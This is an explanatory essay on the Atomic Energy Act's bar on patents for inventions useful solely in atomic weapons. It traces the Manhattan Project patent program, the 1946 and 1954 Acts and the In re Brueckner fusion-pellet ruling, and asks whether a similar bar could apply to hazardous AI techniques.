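# The Atomic Energy Act's Bar on Weapons Patents as a Model for Unpatentable AI Techniques

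## What a patent gives, and what the Atomic Energy Act changed

Since 1946 the United States has refused to grant patents on inventions that have no use outside an atomic weapon. The rule is part of the Atomic Energy Act, which governs nuclear energy and nuclear weapons. Congress enacted the Act in August 1946 and rewrote it in August 1954. In the 2024 compilation of the U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, the bar is in section 151, the first of ten sections in the chapter on patents and inventions. It is a categorical exclusion, a rule that denies patents to a whole class of inventions, however new or useful each one is.

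Some methods of building or using AI may also enable serious harm, and a legislature might want to make these methods, called hazardous AI techniques here, unpatentable. Could it write a bar like section 151 for them, and would world trade law allow it? Would the lack of patents hold the techniques back, or only keep them secret?

### A right to exclude, not a permission

According to the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), which examines applications and grants patents, a patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using, selling or offering to sell an invention in the United States, or importing it into the country. The right generally lasts 20 years from the filing date, as long as the owner pays the maintenance fees.

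A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it does not give the owner permission to use it. Whether the owner may use it depends on other people's patents and on the rest of the law. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, for instance, obtained a US patent on the nuclear reactor. But the Atomic Energy Act, printed in the U.S. Code's title on *The Public Health and Welfare*, makes it unlawful to build, own or run a reactor without a licence. A company with a reactor patent and no licence could therefore stop its rivals from building the reactor but could not build it itself.

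An inventor whose patent application fails may still make, use and sell the invention, and so may everyone else, provided no other law forbids it. Refusing a patent therefore doesn't prohibit anything. If anything, it lets more people use the invention freely, because nobody can sue them for doing so.

According to the USPTO, the federal government may use any patented invention without the owner's permission, though the owner can then claim compensation. So a private patent on a bomb component would not have kept the government from building bombs.

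### What the inventor gives in return

*What is a Patent*, a US government guide, describes a patent as exclusivity for a limited time in exchange for public disclosure of the invention. The application must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person in the field to make and use it, and anyone may do so once the patent expires. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980) that the description requirement helped keep new plants out of the patent system until 1930, because a new variety might differ from an old one only in colour or scent, which breeders often could not put into words.

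A claim is one of the numbered sentences in a patent that define what the owner may stop others from doing. When an owner sues, the court compares the words of the claims with what the accused person makes or does. In *Chakrabarty*, the microbiologist Ananda Chakrabarty had engineered a bacterium that breaks down several components of crude oil. His application for General Electric contained 36 claims of three kinds: the method of producing the bacteria, a mixture of the bacteria with a floating carrier such as straw, and the bacteria themselves. The examiner allowed the first two kinds and rejected the third, but the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that the bacteria were patentable too. An exclusion can therefore bar some claims in an application but not others, and its effect depends a good deal on how a patent lawyer words them.

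The Patent Act allows a patent for any "new and useful" process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter. "Useful" is a modest requirement. The USPTO's *Requirements of 35 U.S.C. 101* (2022), part of its manual for examiners, calls for a specific and substantial use, but the use need not benefit anyone. Section 151 of the Atomic Energy Act refers to inventions "useful solely" in an atomic weapon, so Congress counted use in a weapon as a use. The manual accordingly treats the Atomic Energy Act as a further limit, in addition to the ordinary tests.

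One of those ordinary tests already bars patents on some AI techniques, regardless of how dangerous they are. Courts do not allow patents on laws of nature, natural phenomena or abstract ideas, and abstract ideas include mathematical formulas and mental processes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026), USPTO guidance treats a general method of using a trained neural network to spot anomalies in a data set as an unpatentable abstract idea on generic computer parts. A chip with a particular arrangement of circuits for a neural network can qualify for a patent.

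Inventors who cannot get a patent, or do not want one, can keep a trade secret instead. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. It requires no application or examination, and the protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. This protection is weaker than a patent's because the owner can sue a person who steals the information or breaks a promise of confidence, but not a person who works out the same thing independently. For the public, the main difference is that a trade secret, unlike a patent, keeps the invention out of the public record.

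### Four things a government can do about an invention

"Banning" weapons patents can mean refusing the patent, keeping the application secret, taking ownership of the invention, or prohibiting the activity. The Atomic Energy Act and related laws do all four under separate rules, and each affects the inventor differently.

The examiner refused Chakrabarty's claims on the bacterium. While that rejection stood, General Electric was as free under patent law as before to grow the bacteria and spread them on an oil slick. It only lacked a way to stop a competitor from doing the same with bacteria obtained by some other method.

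The Commissioner for Patents issues a secrecy order when a defence agency finds that disclosing an invention would harm national security. The order forbids disclosure and holds back the patent. It lasts one year, and the government can renew it a year at a time for as long as an agency finds that the national interest requires it. According to the USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), the order covers the subject matter in any form, so an applicant cannot avoid it by publishing an article instead. Under the USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases* (2013), examiners with security clearances still judge the application by the usual tests and then hold it. An inventor under a secrecy order may therefore receive a patent eventually, whereas the inventor of a device useful solely in a bomb cannot.

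These secrecy orders are issued under a different statute from the Atomic Energy Act, and most have little to do with atomic energy. According to USPTO figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. The office imposed 356 of them that year, including one sponsored by the Department of Energy. A separate secrecy rule covers nuclear information without requiring an order.

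When the government takes ownership of a patent, the patent still exists but has a different holder. Under section 152, nuclear inventions made in work for the government's atomic energy agency belong to the agency unless it waives its claim, and the USPTO can issue the patent to the agency instead of the applicant. The invention's description is published as in any other patent, and the government decides who may use the invention.

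Prohibition is the only one of the four aimed at the activity itself. Section 92 of the Act makes it a crime for anyone, inside or outside the United States, knowingly to take part in developing an atomic weapon, or to make, acquire or possess one, except as part of the government's own authorised program. The ban applies with or without a patent, and would still apply if Congress repealed section 151.

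A recent AI proposal is of this last kind. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill, not yet law, to outlaw developing or deploying superintelligent AI. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out prison terms of up to 20 years and likens them to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The summary also includes a new federal agency, export controls and a pause on advanced AI development, but no measure on patents.

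### The patent chapter, section by section

Congress put these measures in separate chapters of the Act. The prohibition on private weapons is in chapter 9, on military application, and the secrecy rules are in chapter 12, on control of information. The bar is a small part of chapter 13, on patents. The table follows the U.S. Code for sections 151 to 157 and an online copy of the Code for sections 158 to 160. The statute still refers to "the Commission", meaning the Atomic Energy Commission, which first held these powers. That agency no longer exists, and its patent functions went to the Energy Research and Development Administration and then to the Department of Energy.

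| Section | Subject |
|---|---|
| 151 | Bar on patents for inventions useful solely in atomic weapons; no patent rights over weapons uses of other inventions; duty to report nuclear inventions |
| 152 | Government ownership of nuclear inventions made under Commission contracts |
| 153 | Compulsory licences: official permission to use an important nuclear patent without the owner's consent, for a royalty |
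| 154 | No court injunctions against people who hold such a licence |
| 155 | Earlier knowledge or use inside the secret atomic program as a ground for refusing a patent |
| 156 | Standard terms for the Commission's patent licences |
| 157 | Patent Compensation Board; rules for compensation, awards and royalties |
| 158 | Court-ordered licences where an owner uses a nuclear patent to break antitrust law |
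| 159 | The Commission's right to demand patents from federally financed research |
| 160 | One-year chance, from August 1954, to revive applications refused under the 1946 Act |

The bar in section 151 has no end date, but some of the other provisions no longer apply. Section 153 covers only patents applied for before September 1979, and the deadline for reviving an application under section 160 passed in 1955.

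### What a patent bar might be for

A legislature might refuse patents on a dangerous technology to keep private parties from controlling it, to keep it secret, or to discourage people from working on it. These aims can conflict, and refusing patents serves some of them much better than others.

The bar on patents does most to limit private control. Without a patent, no private owner can decide who may use the invention, collect royalties on it or sue a rival for using it. A company can still keep some control by keeping its methods secret or by owning the only plant that can carry them out.

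A bar on patents is a poor way to keep inventions secret. The USPTO will not print a patent it has not granted, but the inventor can still describe the invention in a journal unless some other rule forbids it. An inventor who prefers secrecy has one less reason to disclose the invention. Keeping it as a trade secret hides it from competitors, perhaps from foreign governments, and possibly from domestic regulators.

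Section 3 of the 1954 Act lists the purposes of the whole Act, and two of the three aims are recognisable among them. One purpose is government control over the possession, use and production of atomic energy and of special nuclear material, which means plutonium and enriched uranium. Another is a program for controlling, sharing and declassifying Restricted Data, the Act's category for nuclear information that officials have not yet declassified. Discouraging research is not among the purposes, and the first one listed is to foster research and development so as "to encourage maximum scientific and industrial progress". Section 3 does not mention patents, so it is only indirect evidence about section 151, but it suggests that Congress was thinking more of control and secrecy than of slowing research.

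In *Chakrabarty*, the Supreme Court considered whether refusing a patent would slow research. Opponents of the patent argued that genetic engineering might spread disease and pollution or even threaten the human race. The majority answered that refusing patents on micro-organisms was unlikely to end the research or its risks, since much of the work had been done before any researcher could be sure of getting a patent. In its view, the decision could affect only the speed of research, by strengthening or weakening the hope of reward. This is a judge's observation about one field, and it does not establish how large that effect might be. The four dissenters also did not think the future of research was at stake, but for the narrower reason that nobody was contesting Chakrabarty's patents on the process.

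The majority also held that weighing such dangers was a job for Congress, not judges. It wrote that Congress was free to exclude genetically engineered organisms from patent protection, and cited the atomic weapons bar in section 151 for comparison.

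## The wartime patent program and the 1946 revocation

The US government spent four years secretly applying for patents on atomic weapons before Congress barred such patents in 1946. The program grew out of a problem with two patent applications from France.

In May 1939 a group of physicists at the Collège de France in Paris, among them Frédéric Joliot and Hans von Halban, filed for patents on a nuclear reactor. They also filed two applications in the United States, one describing a chain reaction in uranium, with heavy water to slow the neutrons, and the other describing ways to control the reaction, including rods that absorb neutrons. On 7 March 1942 Vannevar Bush, director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which then ran American atomic research, wrote to the Commissioner of Patents, Conway Coe, asking to discuss the American applications.

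According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *70 years ago* (2012), the applications worried Bush because a granted patent would have published the idea of a working reactor and repeated warnings that uranium could explode. It would also have given foreigners a claim on American reactors. Joliot was in occupied Paris, and Bush did not know where he stood. Contesting the applications might have required the government to argue about atomic energy in open court.

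Coe avoided publicity by using a First World War law, which Congress had strengthened in 1940, to keep the French applications secret and withhold the patents. But this only postponed the question of who owned the reactor. The French were still pursuing their claim in 1959, when the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals rejected it because the applications did not teach a skilled person how to build a reactor. Wellerstein finds that a little unfair, and thinks the Patent Office would probably have granted the patents at the time if they had concerned any other industry.

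### Buying up the field by contract

Bush wanted the government itself to own the inventions. In the summer of 1942, President Roosevelt directed that the atomic project be controlled through patents as much as possible, according to the official Manhattan District (1946) history of the program. Captain Robert Lavender, a retired naval officer and attorney, ran the patent program. He worked first for Bush and then also for General Leslie Groves, who headed the Manhattan Project, the Army's program to build the bomb.

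Lavender relied mainly on contracts. Under the OSRD's "long form", a contractor could patent and own its inventions, and the government got a free licence for military use. Under the "short form", a government officer decided whether to file for a patent and who would own it. After Roosevelt's directive, Lavender's lawyers renegotiated long-form contracts into short-form ones and backdated the change to the start of each contract. Established manufacturers could often keep some rights to use their inventions outside the atomic field, but DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, insisted on keeping none from that work.

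Consultants had to agree to sign over their inventions before learning anything about the project. Contractors received their final payment only after certifying that their laboratory notebooks contained no unreported inventions. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) describes a similar declaration that departing staff had to make to the patent office at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The usual price for an inventor's rights was one dollar. According to WVIA's *The Rush to Patent the Atomic Bomb*, the physicist Philip Morrison signed over his share in a patent on the bomb and never received the dollar.

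By the end of 1946, Lavender's staff had docketed about 5,600 inventions in 493 subject classes, from ore processing to the bomb itself. They had approved 2,100 for filing and filed about 1,765 applications, roughly 1,250 of them in the United States and the rest in England and Canada. They filed even on minor inventions of doubtful value, partly because an issued patent would at least count as a publication and make it harder for anyone else to patent the same thing.

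Secrecy orders covered nearly all the applications. WVIA reports that nobody at the Patent Office evaluated them, but according to the Manhattan District history, U.S. examiners usually gave at least two rounds of comments. Lavender's lawyers wanted these comments so they would know how broad a claim the office would allow before they wrote claims on improvements. The government could then suspend the examination under another statute. The most sensitive applications had their own safes and sometimes a single designated examiner. In England and Canada, the patent offices sealed the applications without examining them.

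The applications were themselves a security risk. Most people on the project knew only their own part of the work, and documents used code names, but a patent application had to explain an invention in terms that any engineer in the field could follow. Some officials also feared that spies would file applications on atomic subjects just to see whether they came back stamped secret, though apparently none tried.

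When the wartime patent program began, the bomb was new and no law regulated it. Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* (2008) describes the program as an ad hoc attempt at legal control. In August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima, Secretary of War Henry Stimson said publicly that the government had moved early to control patents so that the weapon would not fall into enemy hands. The law professor Randal Picker (2014) finds this explanation odd, since a country willing to attack the United States would not have respected its patents. He cites Wellerstein's view that the program was really about the government's control of atomic energy after the war.

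### Szilard's bargaining chip

The contracts did not cover inventions that scientists had made before the government began paying them. Glenn Seaborg's team in Berkeley had done most of its basic work on plutonium by then. Enrico Fermi and his Italian colleagues had held a US patent on slowing neutrons since 1940. The physicist Leo Szilard had worked on the chain reaction before the war.

Szilard had already tried to use a patent to get a government's attention. In 1934, years before fission was discovered, he filed a British application on a nuclear chain reaction without knowing what material could sustain one. He asked the British government to keep it secret under a law that let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown. According to *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace 2014), Szilard hoped that military and technical officials would have to study the idea and would then pay for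 experiments. He did not think a patent would stop the Germans. British officials kept the patent secret but did not fund the work.

On 4 December 1942, two days after Fermi's team, including Szilard, ran the first reactor in Chicago, an administrator asked Szilard to file for a patent on the chain reaction. Szilard first wanted to know the policy on inventions made without government money. Wellerstein writes in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* that Szilard hoped owning the rights would give him more say in how the project was run. Groves told him to sign over the rights or leave. Szilard signed because he decided he would have even less influence from outside.

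A contract in Szilard's papers from the United States Engineer Office (1944), dated 1 December 1943, transferred one of his patent applications to the government for $15,417.60. Turchetti cites a biographer's account that Szilard limited the government's payment to his expenses and the customary one-dollar fee, but insisted that a settlement for the chain-reaction patent itself would be worth much more. Giving up the patent rights did not gain him much influence. He stayed at the Chicago laboratory until the end of the war, but OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, from the Department of Energy, describes him there as "something of a pariah".

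### Why Congress went further

In February 1946 Lavender testified before the Senate's Special Committee on Atomic Energy, which was drafting the first Atomic Energy Act. He told the senators that patent applications covered the bomb itself. The chairman, Brien McMahon, asked why that was necessary. Lavender replied that he had expected many outsiders to file applications once the bomb went off, and that in a dispute over who invented something, the first to file has a great advantage.

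Newman and Miller recount the exchange with some mockery in *Patents and Atomic Energy*, observing that a private person who built an atomic bomb could be sued for infringement. James Newman had been the committee's counsel, and both men helped draft the Act, so their account is informed but partisan.

Lavender and Bush thought the Act needed no patent provisions. Lavender argued that the government could already force a sale under existing law, and that inventors could profit only by assigning their atomic patents to it. Newman and Miller objected mainly on grounds of secrecy, because any issued patent would publish the invention. The wartime secrecy law presumably did not apply to applications filed after the war, the statute for suspending examination applied only to inventions the government owned, and both only delayed a patent. They also rejected permanently secret patents, because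 they thought lawsuits over them would be hopelessly confused. Congress therefore had to choose between national security and patent rights.

*Incentives & Awards*, a government study from the mid-1970s, says that Congress feared the means to make atomic weapons would fall into hostile hands, but also wanted to encourage peaceful uses of atomic energy and make their benefits available to everyone.

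### Section 11 of the 1946 Act

Section 11 of the *Act of August 1, 1946, Public Law No. 585* (1946) barred future patents on any invention "useful solely" in producing fissionable material, or in using fissionable material or atomic energy for a military weapon. Fissionable material was roughly what the 1954 Act calls special nuclear material. Because the bar covered production as well as weapons, a machine that could only enrich uranium was unpatentable. The same clause revoked existing patents on such inventions and promised their owners "just compensation".

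Newman and Miller argue that the bar on patenting atomic weapons devices took almost nothing from inventors, because nobody could make such a device without the Atomic Energy Commission's permission, only the government could use an atomic weapon, and the inventor could apply for compensation. If they are right, the bar restricted inventors little more than the Act's other controls already did.

The next clause dealt with dual-use inventions, which have both a hazardous and a harmless use. An inventor could still patent them, but the patent gave no rights over their use in producing fissionable material or in a weapon. Owners of existing patents lost the same rights and were compensated. Newman and Miller's example is a high-vacuum pump, which is useful both for separating isotopes and in ordinary industry. The Commission could license another manufacturer to make the pump for its plants,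 while the patent's owner could still sue rivals who sold it to anyone else. The clause was so broad that it applied even to a patented stepladder or hammer used in producing fissionable material.

Another clause removed patent rights over the use of inventions in nuclear research and development. The owner of a patent on a cyclotron (a type of particle accelerator) could not stop a laboratory from building a copy for its own nuclear research or from trying to improve the design. But the owner could still stop rivals from building cyclotrons to sell to laboratories. The clause was meant to speed up research. Newman and Miller describe its purpose as freeing researchers from licences and royalties, and making it less profitable for companies to suppress inventions.

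The remaining clauses required inventors to report nuclear inventions, made important civilian patents available to licensees who paid royalties, and let the Commission buy or take patents. They also set up the Patent Compensation Board, a tribunal from which Fermi's and Seaborg's groups later sought payment.

Secrecy may explain why the Act refused new patents, but not why it revoked existing ones or limited patent rights over dual-use inventions and research. Patents that had already issued, like the one Fermi's group received in 1940, were public, and revoking the owners' rights could not make them secret again. The clauses on dual-use inventions and research did not hide anything either, because those patents could still be published. All these clauses kept private owners from using patents to obstruct atomic work or control who did it.

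### The patent lawyers' objections

According to Turchetti, the American Bar Association, the Association of Manufacturers and the National Patent Council all attacked the section, and the chairman of the House Patents Committee called it "the end of the patent system". A former assistant commissioner of patents told another House committee that the section copied part of the Soviet constitution with small changes of wording.

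Newman and Miller recall that the fiercest attacks were on compulsory licences for civilian patents, rather than on the bar on weapons patents. That is plausible, because a private company had no market for bombs but might one day have one for atomic power.

At one stage, the House of Representatives replaced the Senate's section with a version that had no secrecy provision. It also voted for the death penalty for unauthorised disclosure of restricted data. Newman and Miller took this to show that the House cared less about secrecy when property was at stake. It may also mean that members relied on the criminal law to protect atomic secrets and saw patents as a separate question.

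When the two chambers met to reconcile their bills, Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado defended the Senate version for 90 minutes, according to Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*. It quotes Miller's later recollection that Millikin thought only the Senate's section could both preserve secrecy and serve the public in a field taxpayers had entirely funded. The Senate version became law.

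The Act gave the government direct control over atomic energy, so the patents it had collected during the war mattered much less. WVIA reports that, as far as Wellerstein could tell, the patents had basically no effect on the course of history.

### What changed in 1954

By 1948 critics were lobbying Congress to remove the patent provisions and restore the incentive for private research. In February 1954 President Eisenhower asked for a wider revision of the Act. He wanted to let private companies develop and use atomic energy, to loosen the rules on secret information and to cooperate more with other countries.

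In the new Act, Congress limited the bar to inventions useful solely in an atomic weapon, so it no longer covered inventions for producing fissionable material. Congress also dropped the research clause and gave up several of the government's powers to take patents. *Incentives & Awards* attributes the narrower bar to a declining fear that private parties would develop atomic weapons. Congress still worried about monopolies, because only a few contractors had access to classified information, so it required the government to own contractors' atomic inventions and kept compulsory licences.

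Patents on wartime technology soon began to appear as the Commission worked through its backlog of secret applications. Fermi and Szilard's reactor patent, which the government owned, issued on 17 May 1955. A 91-page patent on Ernest Lawrence's calutron, a machine that separates uranium isotopes with a magnet, followed a week later. An application from September 1945, on measuring how far a fluorine-containing gas has corroded nickel, did not become a patent until July 2004. Some bomb parts were also patented, after lawyers described them in general terms.

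By 1954 the government no longer needed the bar to keep weapons inventions secret. Two years earlier, as Turchetti notes, Congress had made the system of secrecy orders permanent, which closed the gap that Newman and Miller had complained about. Congress could have let inventors apply for patents on weapons and had the applications kept secret, as many were during the war. But a secrecy order only postpones a patent, and only the bar ensured that nobody would ever own one on a device useful solely in a bomb. Keeping the bar therefore fits the aim of limiting private control much better than the aim of secrecy. There is no sign that Congress meant the bar to discourage research. In 1946 it freed nuclear laboratories from patent claims, and in 1954 it made more inventions patentable as part of opening the field to private companies.

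## The bar on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons

Congress split the surviving bar into two subsections. Under section 151(a), an invention "useful solely" in an atomic weapon gets no patent. Under section 151(b), an invention that also has other uses can get a patent, but the patent gives no rights over the invention's use in atomic weapons. The main court ruling on the words "useful solely" is *In re Brueckner* (1980), which concerned a fuel pellet for nuclear fusion.

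### The wording of the two subsections

In the U.S. Code, subsection (a) begins "No patent shall hereafter be granted", which leaves the USPTO no discretion. Officials decide only whether an invention is "useful solely in the utilization of special nuclear material or atomic energy in an ...", and do not weigh its dangers against its benefits.

"Useful" refers to what the invention can do, not to what the inventor intended or who has bought it. A battery designed for a bomb would also power a torch, so it is useful outside the bomb even if nobody has used one that way. "Solely" means that one other use takes an invention out of subsection (a). Congress set no threshold for how common or valuable that use must be.

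The word "utilization" does not cover production, which the 1946 bar had included. *Piper v. Atomic Energy Commission* was mainly about government ownership of inventions, but Judge Giles Rich explained in dissent that Congress dropped production from the bar so that private patents on it could issue and have real effect. Subsection (b) contains the same phrase about utilization, so read literally, it lets the owner of a patent on an enrichment process enforce it even when the enriched uranium goes into warheads.

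Throughout the Act, as published in the 2023 edition of the U.S. Code, "atomic weapon" means "any device utilizing atomic energy" whose "principal purpose" is use as, or development of, a weapon, a weapon prototype or a weapon test device. Atomic energy includes energy from any nuclear transformation, so the definition covers hydrogen bombs, which rely on fusion, as well as fission bombs. It excludes the means of transporting or propelling the device if that is a separable part. A separable missile would therefore not be part of an atomic weapon, even if it could carry only nuclear warheads, and section 151(a) would not prevent a patent on it.

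The phrase "principal purpose" makes sense in other parts of the Act. Under section 92's ban on private weapons work, for example, a defendant who had built a bomb should not escape conviction because it could also dig a harbour. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon*, an entry in its directives on safety and security, repeats the definition. In section 151, though, Congress combined the definition with a much stricter word, "solely", and an invention can meet one test but fail the other.

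Subsection (b) removes the owner's rights "to the extent" that someone uses the invention in atomic weapons. As under the 1946 Act, the owner can still sue rivals in civilian markets. The USPTO does not have to predict how people will use the invention, because a court can look at what the accused infringer did with it.

Like the 1946 Act, section 151 provides compensation only to owners whose existing rights it revoked. It provides none to the owner of a later patent, because such a patent never confers rights over weapons use.

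### The fuel pellet in *In re Brueckner*

In the late 1960s Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, studied laser fusion, in which a powerful laser heats a tiny pellet of hydrogen fuel until the nuclei fuse and release energy. According to Wellerstein's *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008), his calculations unexpectedly showed that the laser would also crush the pellet inwards, which greatly increased the energy output. Brueckner told the Atomic Energy Commission's director of classification, who advised him to apply for patents to protect his position. He did so while working with KMS, a private company that hoped to build small fusion reactors.

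Laser fusion did have a connection with weapons. Brueckner had consulted at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953 and knew that a hydrogen bomb compresses its fuel. He acknowledged in the interview that this knowledge may have influenced his early designs. The Commission treated laser fusion as classified work for some years, although Brueckner's patent application was unclassified by the time his case reached court.

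The opinion by Judge Miller of the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals reproduces two of the claims. One is for a method of making a small quantity of fusion fuel burn more efficiently. The fuel sits inside an envelope of uranium, surrounded by a layer of aluminium or beryllium. When a laser sets off fusion, fast neutrons from the fuel split uranium atoms in the envelope, which heats the fuel and holds it together longer. The other is for the pellet itself, which has a core of deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen) about a millimetre in radius. Neither claim refers to a weapon.

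The patent examiner nevertheless rejected the claims under section 151(a), and the USPTO's Board of Appeals agreed. The examiner had found that such pellets had always been used mainly to develop weapons, and Brueckner had not refuted this. The Board concluded that the pellet met the Act's definition of an atomic weapon, and that the Act therefore barred a patent.

That conclusion skipped a step, because section 151(a) bars patents only on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons, and a device whose principal purpose is weapons work may have other uses. The Board said that the pellet was useful "solely" in a fuel configuration for laser fusion, and that this configuration was the weapon. Since the pellet was the fuel configuration, this amounted to saying that the pellet was useful solely as a pellet, and nearly any invention would meet such a test.

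When Brueckner asked the Board to reconsider, it conceded that his arguments might be compelling under the ordinary meaning of "atomic weapon", but it considered itself bound by the statutory definition. It answered his point about dual use by again citing the words "principal purpose".

### The Department of Energy takes the inventor's side

The Department of Energy filed a brief against the USPTO's interpretation. It argued that the Board had in effect replaced "useful solely" in subsection (a) with "principal purpose." It said Congress had meant to refuse patents only on inventions with no use outside weapons, and to allow patents on dual-use inventions for their other uses. The department responsible for nuclear weapons thus wanted a narrower bar than the USPTO did.

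The University of Rochester, which had its own laser fusion laboratory, also supported Brueckner. It went further than the department, arguing that the USPTO had no authority to decide whether an invention had weapons uses. Rochester argued that the Act's secrecy rules left that decision to the Department of Energy. Neither that department nor the Department of Defense had found any Restricted Data in the application, so Rochester concluded that no atomic weapon was involved.

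This argument is mistaken because an invention's secrecy doesn't show what it is useful for. Officials could declassify a fifty-year-old warhead design that still had no other use. They could also classify an invention with many civilian uses because it would help a foreign weapons program. The Solicitor, who represented the USPTO, similarly argued that an unclassified application could still concern weapons development.

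The Solicitor made two further arguments. The first was that Brueckner and the department were ignoring the words "principal purpose", even though the sentence introducing the Act's definitions says to find Congress's intent in the words of those definitions. The second was that Brueckner had not rebutted the USPTO's initial case that, when he filed, the pellet's likely principal purpose was weapons development. The Solicitor also said that Brueckner had not shown that the specific pellet he claimed served any purpose at all, in weapons or in peaceful energy production.

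### Any other use defeats the bar

The court reversed the Board. Miller found that the Board was right to look up the definition of "atomic weapon" but had ignored the word "solely" and subsection (b). Even if the pellet met the definition, the USPTO had to show that it was useful solely in an atomic weapon. The record showed that the pellet had other uses, and the court said that the USPTO did not argue otherwise. Section 151(a) therefore did not apply.

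Under this ruling, Brueckner could have a patent even if the pellet's principal purpose was weapons development. The court did not have to decide whether that was its principal purpose, or whether the pellet was an atomic weapon.

To support this reading, Miller cited a footnote in *United States v. Blasius*. In that case, Judge Anderson (1968) upheld the conviction of Harold Blasius, who kept advertising his services after the Patent Office barred him from practice for advertising. The law made it a crime for anyone so barred to present himself as recognised by the Patent Office "or as being qualified" to prepare applications. Blasius argued that he had not broken the law as long as he did not claim to be recognised. Anderson replied that this would make the words about being qualified superfluous, and that courts presume Congress does not put such words in a statute.

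The presumption strongly supports the argument from "solely", because Congress could have left the word out if a weapons-related principal purpose were enough to bar a patent. It gives less support to the Department of Energy's argument that the Board's reading would make "to the extent" in subsection (b) meaningless. That reading would have narrowed subsection (b), but the subsection would still have covered an electronic component designed mainly for radios and also suitable for warheads, because the component's principal purpose was civilian. The argument from "solely" is strong enough to support the result on its own.

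The examiner had also said that section 151(a) would no longer apply if Brueckner added a "peaceful purpose" limitation to his claims. This offer somewhat undermined the rejection, because the limitation would be pointless for a pellet that had no peaceful purpose. Miller rejected the idea for a different reason. Every claim in the field would need the same standard phrase, even though subsection (b) already adds that limitation automatically.

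Brueckner received a US patent titled "Fuel Pellets for Controlled Nuclear Fusion", apparently the one at issue, on 27 October 1981, more than eleven years after he applied. The patent belonged to KMS, and he made no money from it.

### Questions the ruling left open

Because the court treated the pellet's other uses as undisputed, it did not say how much evidence of such uses an inventor needs. The obvious use was power generation. According to LLE's *Special Atomic Energy Commission*, a short history by Rochester's Laboratory for Laser Energetics, a panel advising the Commission found in 1975 that laser fusion was a promising way to generate power. But nobody had built a fusion power plant. Brueckner recalled that his team had expected to ignite the fuel with about a kilojoule of laser energy, and that this estimate was off by a factor of a thousand. He left the company in 1974, when it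 was clear that the calculations had missed something important.

The use that saved the patent was therefore still only hoped for in 1980. Patent law's ordinary requirement of a specific and substantial use should exclude pure speculation. If an invention meets this requirement through a peaceful use, the same evidence would presumably exempt it from section 151(a). *Brueckner* does not settle the harder case of an invention with a proven use in weapons and a merely conceivable use elsewhere.

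The court also left the "principal purpose" question for any later lawsuit over the patent. If KMS had sued a government laboratory for firing such pellets to learn about weapons, subsection (b) would have denied KMS any rights to the extent that the laboratory used atomic energy in an atomic weapon. The definition of a weapon includes devices whose principal purpose is developing one, so a judge would have had to decide whether the pellet was such a device.

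This question is no easier today. Rebeccah Heinrichs of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, notes that people often discuss this kind of fusion as a future energy source, but that it is also central to maintaining the American nuclear arsenal. The United States stopped explosive underground tests in 1992. Since then, experiments at the National Ignition Facility in California and at other sites, including Rochester's own Omega laser, have supplied data for checking computer simulations of weapons. An examiner applying the Board's test would have to decide whether a pellet's main purpose was energy research or weapons research, while the court's test only requires the examiner to find that both uses exist.

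### Patents on parts of the first atomic bombs

Several patents from the wartime program show how little an inventor had to do to avoid the bar on inventions "useful solely" in atomic weapons. Wellerstein identified some of them as parts of the first atomic bombs. He writes that the bar forced every patent on a bomb part to look as if it might be useful for anything.

Alan Ayers's pressure-sensitive switch is one example. The government filed the application in January 1946, and the patent issued in December 1967. The patent presents the switch as a way to detonate any bomb dropped from the air by sensing the change in air pressure as it falls. Wellerstein found that this was the barometric switch from the first atomic bombs. The patent's drawings show the same cable harness as photographs of the Trinity test device and of Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

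The general description leaves out the switch's history, but it is not false. Conventional bombs sometimes need to explode above the ground too, and a switch that responds to air pressure works the same way whatever explosive it sets off. Under *Brueckner*, that is enough, even though Ayers designed the switch for an atomic bomb and the first ones went into atomic bombs.

Donald Hornig's low-impedance switch is a harder case. Its patent application dates from November 1945, and the patent was issued in May 1976. The patent describes a device for "the simultaneous closing of a plurality of electrical circuits." In Fat Man, the switch was part of the unit that fired the bomb's many detonators at almost the same instant. Engineers would now call it a triggered spark gap, and hospitals have used switches of that type in machines that break up kidney stones. Wellerstein is sarcastic about the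 idea that anyone other than a bomb maker would want one. An examiner might reasonably have called the switch useful solely in a bomb in 1945, but would have had trouble doing so thirty years later.

A third patent covered a small antenna that George Schivley and Paul Springer designed to warn pilots that another aircraft was approaching from behind. Bomb designers then adapted the antenna to sense an atomic bomb's height above the ground. The patent issued in October 1948, less than four years after the application. Wellerstein attributes that speed to the antenna not being specific to nuclear work. It is an ordinary dual-use invention, and its inventors did not have to disguise anything.

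When a claim is worded generally, such as one on a switch for any airborne bomb, the Act excludes atomic bombs from it. The owner then has rights over every claimed use except the one the switch was invented for. The loss hardly mattered in these cases because the patents came from the government's own wartime program.

### What is left for the bar to catch

Under *Brueckner*, section 151(a) mainly bars patents on inventions that work only as part of a nuclear explosion. The clearest example is a new arrangement of nuclear material inside a warhead. Even then, an inventor might argue that the invention has a use outside weapons. From the late 1950s to the 1970s, the United States studied and tested nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing natural gas in the Plowshare program. If a court accepted excavation as a real use, a claim on a nuclear explosive might fall outside the bar.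 No court seems to have ruled on such a claim, and the secrecy rules would probably keep most of them from becoming patents.

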